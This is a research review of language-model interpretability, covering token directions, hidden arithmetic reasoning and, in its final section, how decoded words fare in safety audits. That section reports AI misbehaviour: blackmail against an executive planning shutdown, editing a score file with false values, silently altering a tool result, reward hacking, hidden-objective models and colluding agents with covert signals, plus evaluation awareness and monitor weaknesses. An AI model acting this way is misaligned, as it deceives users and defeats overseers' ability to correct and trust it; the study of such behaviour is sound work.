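Cancedda (2024) found another use for weakly read directions in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*. The paper takes the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values in the unembedding matrices of Llama 2 models, which is 256 of 5,120 dimensions in the 13-billion-parameter model. It calls signals along these directions "dark" because they barely affect the logit lens's output.

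Removing dark signals can make a model's predictions worse. Cancedda removed parts of the output of one feed-forward block at a time and measured the loss on 405 English texts. For the block in layer 3 of the 13B model, the loss stayed high unless the filter kept the last 5 percent of directions, no matter how many others it kept.

The reason is that the weights an attention head gives to the current and earlier tokens must add up to 1, even when the head has nothing useful to bring in. Models learn to put the surplus weight on the first token, a marker that opens every text. This is called an attention sink. What the head copies from there should disturb the next prediction as little as possible, so a weakly read direction suits it. The block in layer 3 writes a very large, almost entirely dark vector at the first token, where it stays until the last few layers remove it.

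Cancedda expected dark directions to carry long-range information about the text. To test this, he exchanged the filtered parts of states between different texts, at the same layer and position. The first token can't attend to later tokens, so its state is the same in every text and the exchange doesn't change it. After the exchange, the loss no longer depended especially on the last 5 percent of directions. When he filtered only the first token, the dependence returned. The dark directions therefore seem to matter mainly because they keep the attention sink working.

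With the sink intact, the model could do without many other directions. Removing a quarter of the directions after layer 12, but keeping the darkest, raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. Removing dark directions after layer 3 turned a reply about grizzly bears into repeated fragments, but the reply stayed fluent when a filter removed a tenth of the directions and kept the darkest.

Some other tokens also receive attention from much of the text after them. From about layer 13, their states contain an unusually large dark part, but it points in a different direction from the first token's. Cancedda left open whether these tokens are additional sinks.

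Stolfo and colleagues cite Cancedda's result as further evidence that this seemingly unimportant part of the stream matters. The singular values alone don't reveal either use. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applied the same decomposition to the unembedding matrices of GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and looked at the directions they read most strongly. The largest singular value is 5.9 times the next one in Qwen and 1.9 times in GPT-OSS. The strongest direction in GPT-OSS favours punctuation and words such as "and" and "the". The paper reports only the twenty largest values for each model, so it doesn't test whether these models also have directions that the unembedding barely reads, or what those directions might be used for.

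### Numbers on a curve

Attention sinks and confidence need little more than a vector of the right length. A character count has many possible values that a model has to tell apart. Placing them along one straight direction would put 44 and 45 at almost the same point, while giving each value its own direction would take up many dimensions.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wraps lines, it represents the number of characters so far in the line on a curve that winds through a few dimensions. Neighbouring counts are close together on the curve, and counts further apart are easier to distinguish.

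To break a line correctly, the model has to compare the count with the line's width. If lines are 50 characters wide and the current one has 44, an eight-letter word won't fit. The researchers found attention heads that twist the curve so the model can estimate how much room is left. In a causal test, they replaced the part of the state that lies in the curve's few dimensions with the average for a different count, and the model's choice between a line break and another word changed accordingly. This test, though on a different model, is stronger evidence than the failed number-word swaps on Claude Sonnet 4.5, because it locates a count instead of only ruling out a location.

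In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) report a related shape in three open models. Part of a number's representation grows steadily with the number's size, and other parts go around circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call the whole shape a generalized helix.

The circle that repeats every 10 shows why this could help with addition. Each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, which puts 7 at 252 degrees and 8 at 288 degrees. Their angles add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees. That is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. A network can get the coordinates of the sum from those of the two numbers with the standard formula

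cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and a similar one for the sine. The larger circle and the straight part help to supply the rest of the answer.

For their causal test, the two researchers fitted a helix to the models' states and replaced the real states with the fitted points. This restored much of the models' preference for the correct sum, so the helix captures something that the models use. The researchers also propose that the models add by combining the angles of the two numbers, and they support this proposal with further edits.

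Curves like these suggest one way a number-word swap could fail. The token directions for "three" and "five" might capture the circle that repeats every 10 but miss the other circles. A swap would then change only one part of the number, and later layers would receive parts of two numbers. This is a guess about Claude, but one could test it by intervening on the whole curve instead of the token directions.

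### How the weights treat token directions

Token directions account for little of the variance, but the rest of the network responds to them unusually strongly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this by feeding a vector of length 1 along a single direction into the next feed-forward block and measuring the length of the output. The direction's gain is this length divided by the typical output length for random directions.

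For J-lens directions, the gain is near 1 in the early layers, rises to about 10 in the middle layers and falls again in the last layers. The directions that individual neurons write to are a better comparison than random ones, because the model uses them. Their gain stays near 1 at every depth.

Some of this difference probably comes from the method itself. The J-lens finds directions by their average effect on the final state, and anything the next block amplifies is more likely to affect that state. Measuring how much the words themselves contribute would require comparing J-lens directions with other directions that affect the final state equally strongly but correspond to no token.

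SAE features give a partial check because the autoencoder learns them without using the lens. The features with the most peaked readouts have the highest gain, while the gain of the less peaked half stays near 1. In the early part of the middle range, the most peaked features have a higher gain than the J-lens directions, which the researchers take as a sign that the lens only approximates the directions the model uses.

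To see which features individual neurons read, they also drew equal numbers of SAE features from six levels of peakedness and found the one that best matched each neuron's input weights. With no preference, each level would match about 17 percent of the neurons. In the early middle layers, the most peaked level matched as much as 42 percent, and the least peaked matched 6 percent. Peaked features matched what neurons write most strongly later in the middle layers. Many neurons therefore seem to read nameable content soon after it appears, and more of them write it as the model gets closer to an output.

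Attention heads carry this content from one token to another. The researchers scored each head on how strongly and how faithfully it passes on J-lens directions. When a faithful head receives the direction for "lightning", its output still resembles "lightning" more than any other word. They called the top 1 percent of heads in the middle layers broadcast heads. These scored much higher than the best heads for any of the comparison sets, including a rotated copy of the J-lens directions that preserves the angles between them.

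Removing the broadcast heads had these effects, compared with removing equally many random heads from the same layers:

| Measure | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 decoded words that stay in the top 25, at the most affected middle layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the most likely next token changes | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of reporting an injected concept (0.54 in the intact model) | 0.09 | Slightly above the intact model |

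The last row comes from the experiment in which researchers add a concept such as "lightning" during the user's turn and ask the model what it detects. The model answers later in the text, so attention has to carry the concept forward to the answer. The drop from 0.54 to 0.09 shows that this transfer depends mostly on a very small set of heads.

Some effect from removing these heads was to be expected, since the researchers chose them for copying J-lens directions and the injected concept is one. The small change in next-token predictions suggests that ordinary text depends much less on these heads. It would be useful to test whether removing them also disrupts unnamed information, such as the width of the previous line. If it did, they would be general-purpose copying heads that happen to handle words well.

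The information that determines where a head attends also seems somewhat harder to name with tokens than the information the head carries. Compared with random directions, J-lens directions better match the weights that choose which positions to attend to, but they match the weights that move content between positions even more strongly. Unnamed directions may therefore help determine where heads attend, as they do with Llama 2's attention sinks.

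### Why would a model favour words?

No one knows why a network would treat nameable directions differently. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* conjectures that this happens because a language model can act only by producing tokens, so whatever it computes must eventually change which token comes next. If an intermediate result is already in a form close to the vocabulary, later layers need to do little to turn it into output, and the model can name the result directly when asked.

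On this view, a system that can act in other ways should also have other formats. The researchers predict that language models that also generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace. Humans, who move as well as speak, have thoughts about shapes and movements that are hard to put into words.

Their alternative explanation is that words are the simplest format for everything between a language model's input and output, because both are mostly words. This seems less convincing because in models with separate input and output matrices, a token's two vectors are nearly at right angles, so the model would still have to translate one into the other. The J-lens directions belong to the output side, which fits the first explanation better.

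Alternatively, the lens may find a verbal format because it can detect only words. Swaps with the template lens worked about as well for names of several tokens as for single-token words, which gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. A concept apparently doesn't need its own token to have the kind of influence that J-lens directions have, though the template lens can still find only things the model could say.

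One could test the conjecture by training two models on the same text with different vocabularies, so that "photosynthesis" is one token in the first model and several in the second. If having a token matters, the direction for photosynthesis should have a higher gain in the first model. If the gain is the same in both, it may depend instead on whether the model can express the concept at all, or on how often later layers use it. A model that takes images as input but outputs only text could help separate these two possibilities. If gain depends on use, this model should learn to amplify some visual details that it uses often but can't easily describe. It shouldn't amplify them if gain depends on whether it can express them.

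## Do models trained to reason without words still use token directions?

Some models work through several steps without writing them down. If language models tend to use token directions because their results must eventually become words, the unwritten steps might use some other format. Researchers can test this precisely on small arithmetic and lookup tasks, because they know the correct value at every step and can check whether a lens recovers it.

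### Sums behind a row of dots

Reasoning can be hidden by replacing it with filler tokens, such as a row of dots, that are the same for every question. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) did this with a four-layer model and a puzzle about sums. The model gets a list of numbers and has to decide whether any three add up to zero when each digit is added separately and carries are dropped. For example, the list might be A = 05, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13. A written solution goes through the pairs: A + B = 70, A + C = 27, A + D = 18, B + C = 97, B + D = 88 and C + D = 35. Adding B to the last pair gives 00, so the answer is yes.

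Each pair's sum is independent of the others, so the model can compute each one at a different dot's position and compare the results at the end. Dots help much less when each step needs the previous result, because a dot, unlike a written number, doesn't feed that result back into the first layer as input.

Pfau and colleagues trained the model on an equal mix of written solutions and dots. With 12 numbers in the list, it was always right when it had dots. Models that had to answer immediately reached only 66 percent, despite five times as many training steps. They then froze everything except the last attention layer and retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, so the states at those positions contained computation useful for the answer. But using the dots was hard to learn, and they gave almost no advantage if the training data had no written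 solutions, or only solutions whose later steps depended on earlier ones.

*Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Bharadwaj, 2024) applied the logit lens to a similar four-layer model. The tokens decoded from the first two layers were mostly numbers from the puzzle and its intermediate steps. By the last layer, a dot ranked first and the number from the hidden step often ranked second. Bharadwaj concludes that the model does the reasoning in early layers and then overwrites it with a dot.

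Half of the training examples had written solutions, so the second-place numbers may simply be what the model would write in that format. Bharadwaj also recovered whole solutions by picking the best token other than a dot and feeding it back into the model, but this lets the model write out its reasoning. The model may also have hardly needed the dots, since the lists had only seven numbers and Pfau and colleagues found that a model could learn to solve lists of six without any dots.

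Better evidence comes from two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer (2026) tested them on recalling facts, combining numbers, manipulating strings and computing with rules given in the prompt. With the logit lens, the retrieved facts appeared early and their combination in late layers. Brauer also took two examples and swapped the stored information that later positions read from their filler tokens. The outputs switched accordingly, so the models were using what the filler positions held.

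An automatic procedure that used a language model to judge the decoded candidates recovered 82 to 94 percent of the intermediate values from the hidden states. Without the judge, the correct value was among the top two tokens 35 to 85 percent of the time. The result without the judge better measures how directly the states align with tokens, since the judge may fill gaps with its own reasoning.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that some filler tokens help more than others, and that the best ones differ between models. This suggests that the benefit depends on how a model represents the filler, since the filler's meaning is unrelated to the question.

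### Vectors in place of words

Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses no filler and instead feeds a hidden vector back into the model. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) explains that this vector is the final-layer state just before the unembedding. An ordinary model would turn that state into a word and read the word back in. Coconut skips that conversion, although the unembedding could still decode the vector.

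CODI, a related method, gives the hidden steps more guidance. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes how the same network acts as both teacher and student. The teacher writes out its reasoning, while the student learns to reach the same answer through hidden vectors. Training also makes the student's states more similar to the teacher's at a chosen point.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, looked inside a three-layer CODI model with six hidden vectors. Its task is to multiply a running value by the next number, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by 50. Given 7, 9 and 3, it should calculate:

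1. 7 × 9 + 1 = 64, which leaves 14.
2. 14 × 3 + 1 = 43, which is the answer.

The logit lens decoded the intermediate value (14 in this example) from all six hidden vectors, with average probabilities between 0.36 and 0.71. To find out where the model used it, Liang and Pan changed the second input number and copied states from the original run into the changed one. Copying the state at the marker that opens the hidden reasoning could restore every correct answer. Copying the first hidden vector restored about 80 percent, and the second about 70 percent in the earlier layers. Copying the later vectors restored none, although the logit lens could still decode the value from them.

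In another test, the researchers let the answer position read only one of these positions at a time. The vector at any one of the first four was enough to keep most of the accuracy, so the third and fourth hold copies of the value that the model can use but normally doesn't depend on. Neither test gave evidence that the model uses the copies in the last two.

The hidden steps also stopped matching the written ones as the chains got longer. With four or more operations, and still with 31, the lens reliably found only the last intermediate value, or sometimes the last two. When the researchers replaced 50 with a prime number such as 41, accuracy dropped sharply and the lens no longer found even the last intermediate value.

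Liang and Pan explain this difference with arithmetic. When the remainder is taken after division by 50, multiplying by 10 can give only 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. Ten different running values lead to each result, and later steps cannot recover which one it was. Of the multipliers from 1 to 49, 29 share a factor with 50 and merge values in this way. The model therefore needs only a rough summary of the early steps and the exact details of the last few. When the divisor is prime, no allowed multiplier merges values, so every early input still affects the answer.

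### Running the same layers again

Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, processes the input with two blocks, runs the next four repeatedly, and prepares the output with two coda blocks. With 16 passes through the repeated blocks, a state goes through 68 blocks before the model produces a token. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* tests whether these passes work like written steps. If they do, then for 2 × 3 + 1, the intermediate result, 6, should rise in the readout before the answer, 7.

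The researchers told Huginn to give only the final answer, and it got 19 percent of 2,000 such questions right. From those it got right, they kept 67 whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. They recorded the rank of each result after every pass.

First, they had to choose where to decode, because the logit lens and the coda lens, which runs the coda first, gave very different words for the same state. These are some of the top words after the sixteenth pass:

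| State | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| After the first repeated block | 5, 3, 1 | answer, answers, clarification |
| After the fourth repeated block | inc, unity, friendships | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

On 100 arithmetic questions, nearly all of the coda lens's top five tokens after the fourth block were numbers or minus signs, while the logit lens gave almost none. In the first two blocks, the pattern was reversed. The coda normally receives only the fourth block's output, so it isn't surprising that the coda lens fails on earlier outputs. The researchers suggest that the fourth block's output looks different because it has to serve both the coda and the next pass.

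They therefore tracked the results with the logit lens after the third block and with the coda lens after the fourth. With both lenses, the intermediate and final results rose quickly together in the first few passes, and the final result stayed ahead on average. The researchers conclude that there is little evidence of hidden step-by-step reasoning. In most examples, the two results changed places around the sixth pass, which might mean that the model revises its answer, but the researchers left this for later work.

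The comparison token, "the", is a weak control. A model about to output a digit may rank all digits higher, so 6 could rise along with 7 even if the model never computed 6. Comparing 6 with a digit that plays no part in the calculation would show whether 6 rose because it was the intermediate result. Four blocks might also be enough to do both operations in one pass, in which case the ranks could not separate them.

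Huginn's performance is a further reason to doubt that it reasons much in its repeated passes. When it answered school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, increasing the number of passes from 4 to 32 raised its accuracy from 3.1 to 4.9 percent, and increasing it to 256 brought no further gain. When it wrote out its reasoning, it reached 24.9 percent under strict scoring.

### Following a chain of relations

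In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) found much clearer hidden steps in small looped transformers, which repeat the same three blocks. One of their tasks gives the model a starting entity and a list of relations to follow. In a hypothetical example, the model starts at Anna and follows "manager", then "neighbour". If Anna's manager is Ben and Ben's neighbour is Carla, the hidden step is Ben and the answer is Carla. Training scored only the final answer.

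The paper compared two existing designs. MR-Loop adds the input again on every pass and runs one pass per input token. DR-Loop receives the input once, and its number of passes in training doesn't depend on the input's length. Both were trained on up to 11 relations.

In MR-Loop, the running entity appears at the marker where the model will give its answer. The model's own output layer decoded it correctly at every pass, even on chains of 14 relations. In DR-Loop, each entity appears at the position of the relation that leads to it, so the decodable entities move along the input. The average probability of the correct entity reached at least 0.95 at trained positions and about 0.9 at the twelfth and thirteenth positions.

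The group then swapped states between examples to test whether the models use these entities. In MR-Loop, they replaced the state at the answer marker with one from another chain. If the new state holds Dora, the model should output Dora's neighbour instead of Ben's. The model output the predicted entity 95 percent of the time at the fourteenth relation, which is beyond anything in training. In DR-Loop, they replaced the state at the fifth relation with one from a chain that had a different starting entity. The final answer changed to the predicted one in 73 percent of cases, compared with DR-Loop's normal accuracy of 86 percent on these chains.

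These tests copy a whole state, which may carry more than the entity's name. But the model combined the copied entity with a relation from the new chain, which would not happen if the copied state held only a finished answer.

### Readable but no longer usable

DR-Loop also provides an unusually clear example of a value that the model can't use even though a lens can decode it. When Liang and colleagues copied a newly computed entity to a later position, the average probability that the model gave to the correct next entity peaked at 0.65. When they instead copied the same entity's state from five passes later, that probability reached only 0.04, although the output layer still decoded the state correctly 96.9 percent of the time.

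Adding the average difference between new and old states to the old states raised the probability back to 0.70, and subtracting it from new states lowered the probability to 0.03. This direction works for different entities, so it can't simply be an entity's name. It acts more like a marker of whether the entity is ready for the next step, and it doesn't show up in the list of decoded words.

MR-Loop marks its relations in a similar way. Replacing the state of the relation due next with its state from two passes later makes the model skip that relation. At the fourteenth relation, this cut the rate of correct next steps to 9 percent. Adding the average difference between the states of unused and used relations brought the rate back to 94 percent, while adding a random direction of the same length had no effect.

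### Past the trained length

Both models fail on longer chains. MR-Loop answered correctly 70 percent of the time with 20 input tokens but 1.6 percent with 30. Liang and colleagues traced much of this failure to the state at the answer marker. Between the twelfth and nineteenth relations of the longest chains, MR-Loop took the correct next step 5.5 percent of the time. When they copied in the marker's state from a shorter version of the same chain, the rate rose to 83.6 percent, so the relations were still usable.

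In DR-Loop, the readout weakened as the chain went on. With 29 relations, the highest probability of the correct entity fell from 0.98 at the fifth relation to 0.71 at the sixteenth. Neither model reliably corrected its mistakes, so even a small error rate adds up. If each step has a 5 percent chance of introducing the first error, a 29-step chain stays correct only 23 percent of the time.

However, a model can answer correctly without a readable chain. On the multiply-and-add task with remainders after division by 50, MR-Loop solved longer problems than it had trained on, although its early intermediate values were hard to decode. It also succeeded when the divisor was 11, a prime number, and there the readout showed a much more complete chain.

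### Units that detect without naming

Other researchers have tried to make a model's computation readable from the start. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) trained a 125-million-parameter model whose feed-forward units each combine two detectors, A and B, with values between 0 and 1. A unit computes either A × B, for "A and B", or A × (1 − B), for "A and not B". If A responds to kings and B to France, the first kind of unit is active when both are present. A unit can write anything to the residual stream.

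To make the detectors decisive, Oskin penalised values near the middle by adding v(1 − v) to the training loss, where v is a detector's value. This backfired, because a detector that is always 0 also avoids the penalty. The average penalty can be written as

average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance

where μ is the detector's average value. For a useful detector that is 1 half the time and 0 the other half, this is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. For a dead one, it is 0 − 0 = 0. Oskin therefore added another penalty for detectors whose values barely vary, and let each unit learn how far to behave like an ordinary one. In the resulting model, 78 percent of the feed-forward detectors were both decisive and responsive to the input. Its language performance was about the same as a conventional model's.

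It was harder to name what the units write. The logit lens gave a recognisable category of words for only 38.7 percent of them. Counting units that either the logit lens or a learned lens could name raised the share to 65.3 percent. The learned lens helped most in the middle layers. When the model completed "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst", the learned lens showed "worst" at layer 3 and "opposite" at layer 5, while the logit lens showed nothing relevant until layer 9.

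The exact percentages depend on the method, since Oskin's catalogue of names has only seven categories and a broader one might name more units. The results also come from a single training run of a small model. But some of the unnamed content seems abstract. One pattern, spread over 21 units, responds to clause and sentence boundaries and decodes to no particular token. By contrast, one unit detects newlines almost perfectly.

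Oskin edited units to promote a chosen word and measured how much the output changed where the unit was inactive. Editing units with nameable outputs tended to cause more of these side effects, so a nameable output was not a sign that a unit could be edited precisely, either. The best predictor of a precise edit was how sharply the unit switched on and off.

### Where does the alignment come from?

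In these models, a hidden step seems to line up with a token when training has required the model to output the same kind of value somewhere. Liang and Pan could still read the values in CODI after they stopped training the student's states to match the teacher's, but not after they also removed the teacher's task of writing out the steps.

This may also hold for the looped models, although nobody trained them to output intermediate results. Their training mixed short chains with long ones, so the entity reached after three relations is a hidden step in a long chain and the final answer to a short one. The model had therefore already learned to output that entity. Reusing the same format for longer chains would make the hidden steps readable without any further training signal.

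One could test this by ending every chain with a relation from an entity to a colour, so that the model would output only colours. If the lens still decoded the intermediate entities, training to output them couldn't be the reason.

A shared matrix for input and output can't be the main reason, because MR-Loop has separate matrices and its output layer still decodes the running entity perfectly. Being close to the output isn't enough either, since the logit lens fails on the Huginn block that feeds the coda. Oskin's results are consistent with this. Training put pressure on what the units detect but not on what they write, and many ended up with clear detectors and unnamed outputs.

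The task determines which values the model needs to keep. Suppose the model is tracking remainders after division by 50 and the next multiplier is 25. It then needs to keep only whether the running value is odd or even. If that value is 14, a lens could fail to decode "14" because the model has kept only "even" and hasn't stored 14 in any form. A probe for odd and even values would detect what it kept.

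When a readout fails, the model's accuracy helps narrow down the explanation. With prime numbers, CODI lost both its readable steps and most of its ability to do the task, so it probably never learned the steps. MR-Loop's correct answers with 50 are more likely to come from a shortcut or a coarser value. For Huginn, the ranks alone aren't enough to choose between explanations.

An edit like those on the looped models could test whether Huginn uses an intermediate step. While Huginn works on 2 × 3 + 1, one could replace its state after an early pass with the state from 2 × 4 − 3, which has an intermediate result of 8 and an answer of 5. If the answer changes to 9, the later passes have added 1 to the copied 8, so Huginn uses an intermediate step. If it changes to 5, the copied state probably already contained the final answer or the instruction to subtract 3.

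## What can decoded words reveal in a safety audit, and what can they miss?

Developers audit their models for harmful tendencies, mostly by putting them in test situations and reading what they write. This works less well if a model recognises the test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 recognised evaluations 12.5 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5 percent of the time. But the rate of unprompted mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 percent for Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one frontier model because its outputs so often mentioned being tested.

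Decoded words might show what a model leaves unsaid. Researchers can best test this on models whose secret they already know because someone trained it into them.

### Models with a known secret

Marks and colleagues trained a model to believe that reward models, which score answers during training, have certain biases, such as preferring recipes that include chocolate. The model learned to cater to these biases and to hide that it was doing so. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the J-lens at the start of this model's replies and looks for "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 tokens in the middle layers. The words appeared consistently, whether the user asked for a banana bread recipe or asked "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a baseline model without the hidden objective. The logit lens found neither word in the trained model.

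The comparison with the baseline is good evidence that the training left a trace. It doesn't show that an auditor would have discovered the objective, because the researchers knew which two words to look for. Most of the words on the list were ordinary ones such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot". Marks and colleagues originally used this model to test whether teams of auditors could work out its objective, so researchers could repeat the test with teams that have only the J-lens.

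In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) used a language model to audit models trained to keep a secret, such as the word "gold" or the user's gender. They gave the auditor either words decoded from the middle layers, with the logit lens or other methods, or descriptions of SAE features. The decoded words were more useful than the descriptions for all three kinds of secret-keeping model. When the secret was the user's gender, the lists also contained words for the opposite gender, which could mislead an auditor, but the highest-ranked words consistently indicated the correct gender.

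A lens is well suited to finding these secrets, since a secret like "gold" is a single word that stays the same in every conversation. An intention to deceive, however, may have no obvious name and may be present only in some situations.

### An intention, or something the model has read?

A second model with a known problem comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues. It reward hacks, meaning that it exploits flaws in how its coding tasks are scored. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares four versions:

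1. A baseline with ordinary supervised training.
2. A version fine-tuned on invented documents that describe ways to cheat on coding tasks.
3. The same model after reinforcement learning on coding tasks, during which it learned to cheat and began to misbehave more broadly.
4. The same model after safety training, which fixed its behaviour in chats but not in longer coding work.

The researchers gave each version 40 ordinary coding prompts. In half of them, the user requested a function for their own system, and the other half included a test that the code had to pass. They then counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared in the top ten decoded words.

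One prompt was a request for a function that checks credit card numbers. When the researchers made the reply begin with "I" and decoded the state at that token, the baseline's words included "code" and "request", while the other three versions gave "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". Over all 40 prompts, the baseline showed almost no such words and the others showed many. The difference was smaller when the researchers averaged over the first 20 tokens of the model's own reply.

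Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the study, concludes that the model's malicious goal was evident even when the model wasn't acting on it. But the decoded words were already common in the second version, before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made them more common, and safety training made them somewhat less common. The documents may have taught the model to associate its coding replies with deception, whether or not it planned to deceive.

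One could check this by training another model on documents that describe the same tricks but say that the assistant never uses them. If "secretly" appeared just as often among the decoded words, it would reflect the topic of the training documents rather than a tendency to use the tricks.

On prompts unrelated to code, the J-lens showed no deception words in any version. An auditor who tested only chats would therefore have found none, even in a model that cheats at programming.

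### Changing what a model suspects

Nobody knows in advance what a production model's readout should contain, so an intervention is more informative than a list of decoded words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down that day. As Claude reads the emails, the decoded words include "leverage" and "threat". "Fake" and "fictional" also appear early, so Claude may have recognised that the situation was staged.

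The researchers ablated the directions for 28 tokens of this kind, including "simulation", "benchmark" and "scenario", at every position in the middle layers. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. With the directions ablated, Claude said it was being tested in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0.

The first result partly follows from how the J-lens is defined. The blackmail result is more interesting because none of the 28 tokens relates to blackmail. It is also unlikely to be chance. If a model never attempts blackmail in 180 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.7 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent interval), but that rate would give about three attempts, not the 13 observed.

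Claude still refused in most of the edited runs, often because it considered blackmail wrong regardless of its situation. So its good behaviour doesn't depend only on suspecting a test. The edit may also have impaired its reasoning in other ways, since words like "scenario" and "experiment" are useful for more than recognising tests. Removing equally active but unrelated directions in the same scenario would show how much of the increase in blackmail comes from this impairment.

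*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) includes a control of this type in an experiment on the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in which two agents cheat at a card game. One agent uses casual remarks to signal whether the card count is negative, neutral or "hot", and the other, the receiver, has to work out the signal. The researchers swapped the receiver's directions for "Negative" and "HOT" at every position except the last, where the receiver gives its interpretation.

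The receiver then interpreted 30 percent of the negative hands as hot, up from 2 percent. When the swap was 1.25 times as strong, it interpreted 57 percent as hot. Swapping random pairs of tokens at that strength kept the rate at or below 2 percent. The receiver therefore seems to use these token directions to decode a signal that the public messages conceal. This evidence is independent of Anthropic, although the researchers used the company's method.

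### Training on reflections that never happen

If a model reasons with directions for words it could say, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it behaves there, even if nobody asks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this prediction with counterfactual reflection training:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 starts work on ten thousand tasks, and the researchers cut each one off at a random turn.
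2. They add a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. Haiku writes a reflection while it can see twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave.
4. The researchers remove the principles and train Haiku to produce the reflection without them. They train only on the text of the reflection, not on the work that came before it.

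In the tests that followed, nobody asked the model to reflect, and it wrote no reflections. One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent failed to find a software bug and then made one up by editing the source code. The model wrote a progress summary as that agent, and a grader model scored each summary from 0, for admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. The other test used 100 professional roles with a hidden instruction to deceive, for example by exaggerating legal risks to charge higher fees.

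After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" ranked higher in the readout before the model began its answer. The researchers picked out the words about ethics and reflection that had risen most, 176 for the first test and 63 for the second, and ablated their directions. Lower scores are more honest:

| Test | Model | Score | Score after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up bug | Original | 0.25 | 0.25 |
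| Made-up bug | Trained on reflections | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive role | Original | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Deceptive role | Trained on reflections | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the first test, the ablation removed most of the benefit, reducing the gap between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03. The second test gives much weaker support, because the ablation also made the original model more deceptive and the gap shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of the improvement in that test must depend on something other than these 63 directions.

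The swaps showed that later layers use token directions to look up facts or do sums. This experiment adds causal evidence that the swaps couldn't provide. The researchers used the workspace account to predict behaviour, trained a model based on that prediction, and found that the improvement in one test depended almost entirely on the directions identified in that account.

The ablation didn't change the original model's score in the first test, which suggests that it doesn't just make any model less honest. But the ethical words were less active in that model, so the same ablation probably removed less from it. A better control would ablate 176 directions that became equally active during training but have nothing to do with ethics.

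It is also unclear whether the reflections have to fit the tasks. Ten thousand texts about honesty might improve a model's behaviour whichever tasks they are attached to. Repeating the training with each reflection attached to the wrong task would show whether the model learns to consider honesty in particular situations or just becomes more honest overall.

### Two anecdotes from audits

Individual transcripts are the weakest evidence, although they are the most vivid. In one from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the readout included "manipulation" as the model typed the false values and "realistic" during the sentence where it decided to make the edit. The researchers think the model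 was trying to make the numbers look plausible.

That may be right, but the decoded words add only a possible motive for the misconduct, since anyone reading the transcript could already see that the model had edited the file. The researchers also selected these words and positions from a long transcript, and "realistic" could have an innocent meaning in a discussion of performance data.

In a second transcript from the same audit, a tool gave a wrong result, and the model replaced it with the correct one without telling the user. The word "hiding" appeared in the readout before the tool returned anything, so the model couldn't yet have known about any error to hide. The researchers attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. An auditor who hadn't noticed that instruction could easily have concluded that the model was planning to deceive the user.

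### How often is the alarm false?

An auditor needs to know how often suspicious words appear when nothing is wrong. Molinari and Bettineschi measured this with groups of four agents, two of which had private instructions to work against the group's task. Just before each agent replied, the researchers checked its top ten decoded words in the middle layers for terms related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse. At least one such term appeared in 86 of 100 colluding agents, but also in 33 of the same agents when they had honest instructions. Words of remorse distinguished colluding from honest agents much better, appearing in 51 and 3 respectively.

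At these rates, a monitor would raise mostly false alarms if collusion were rare. Suppose one agent in 100 colludes. A monitor that used all three groups of words would flag about 33 honest agents for every 100 it checked, and only about one flagged agent in 39 would be guilty. If it used only words of remorse, about one in seven would be guilty, but it would miss half of the colluders. A monitor might do even worse on agents that collude without being told to, since some of the words may come from the instructions.

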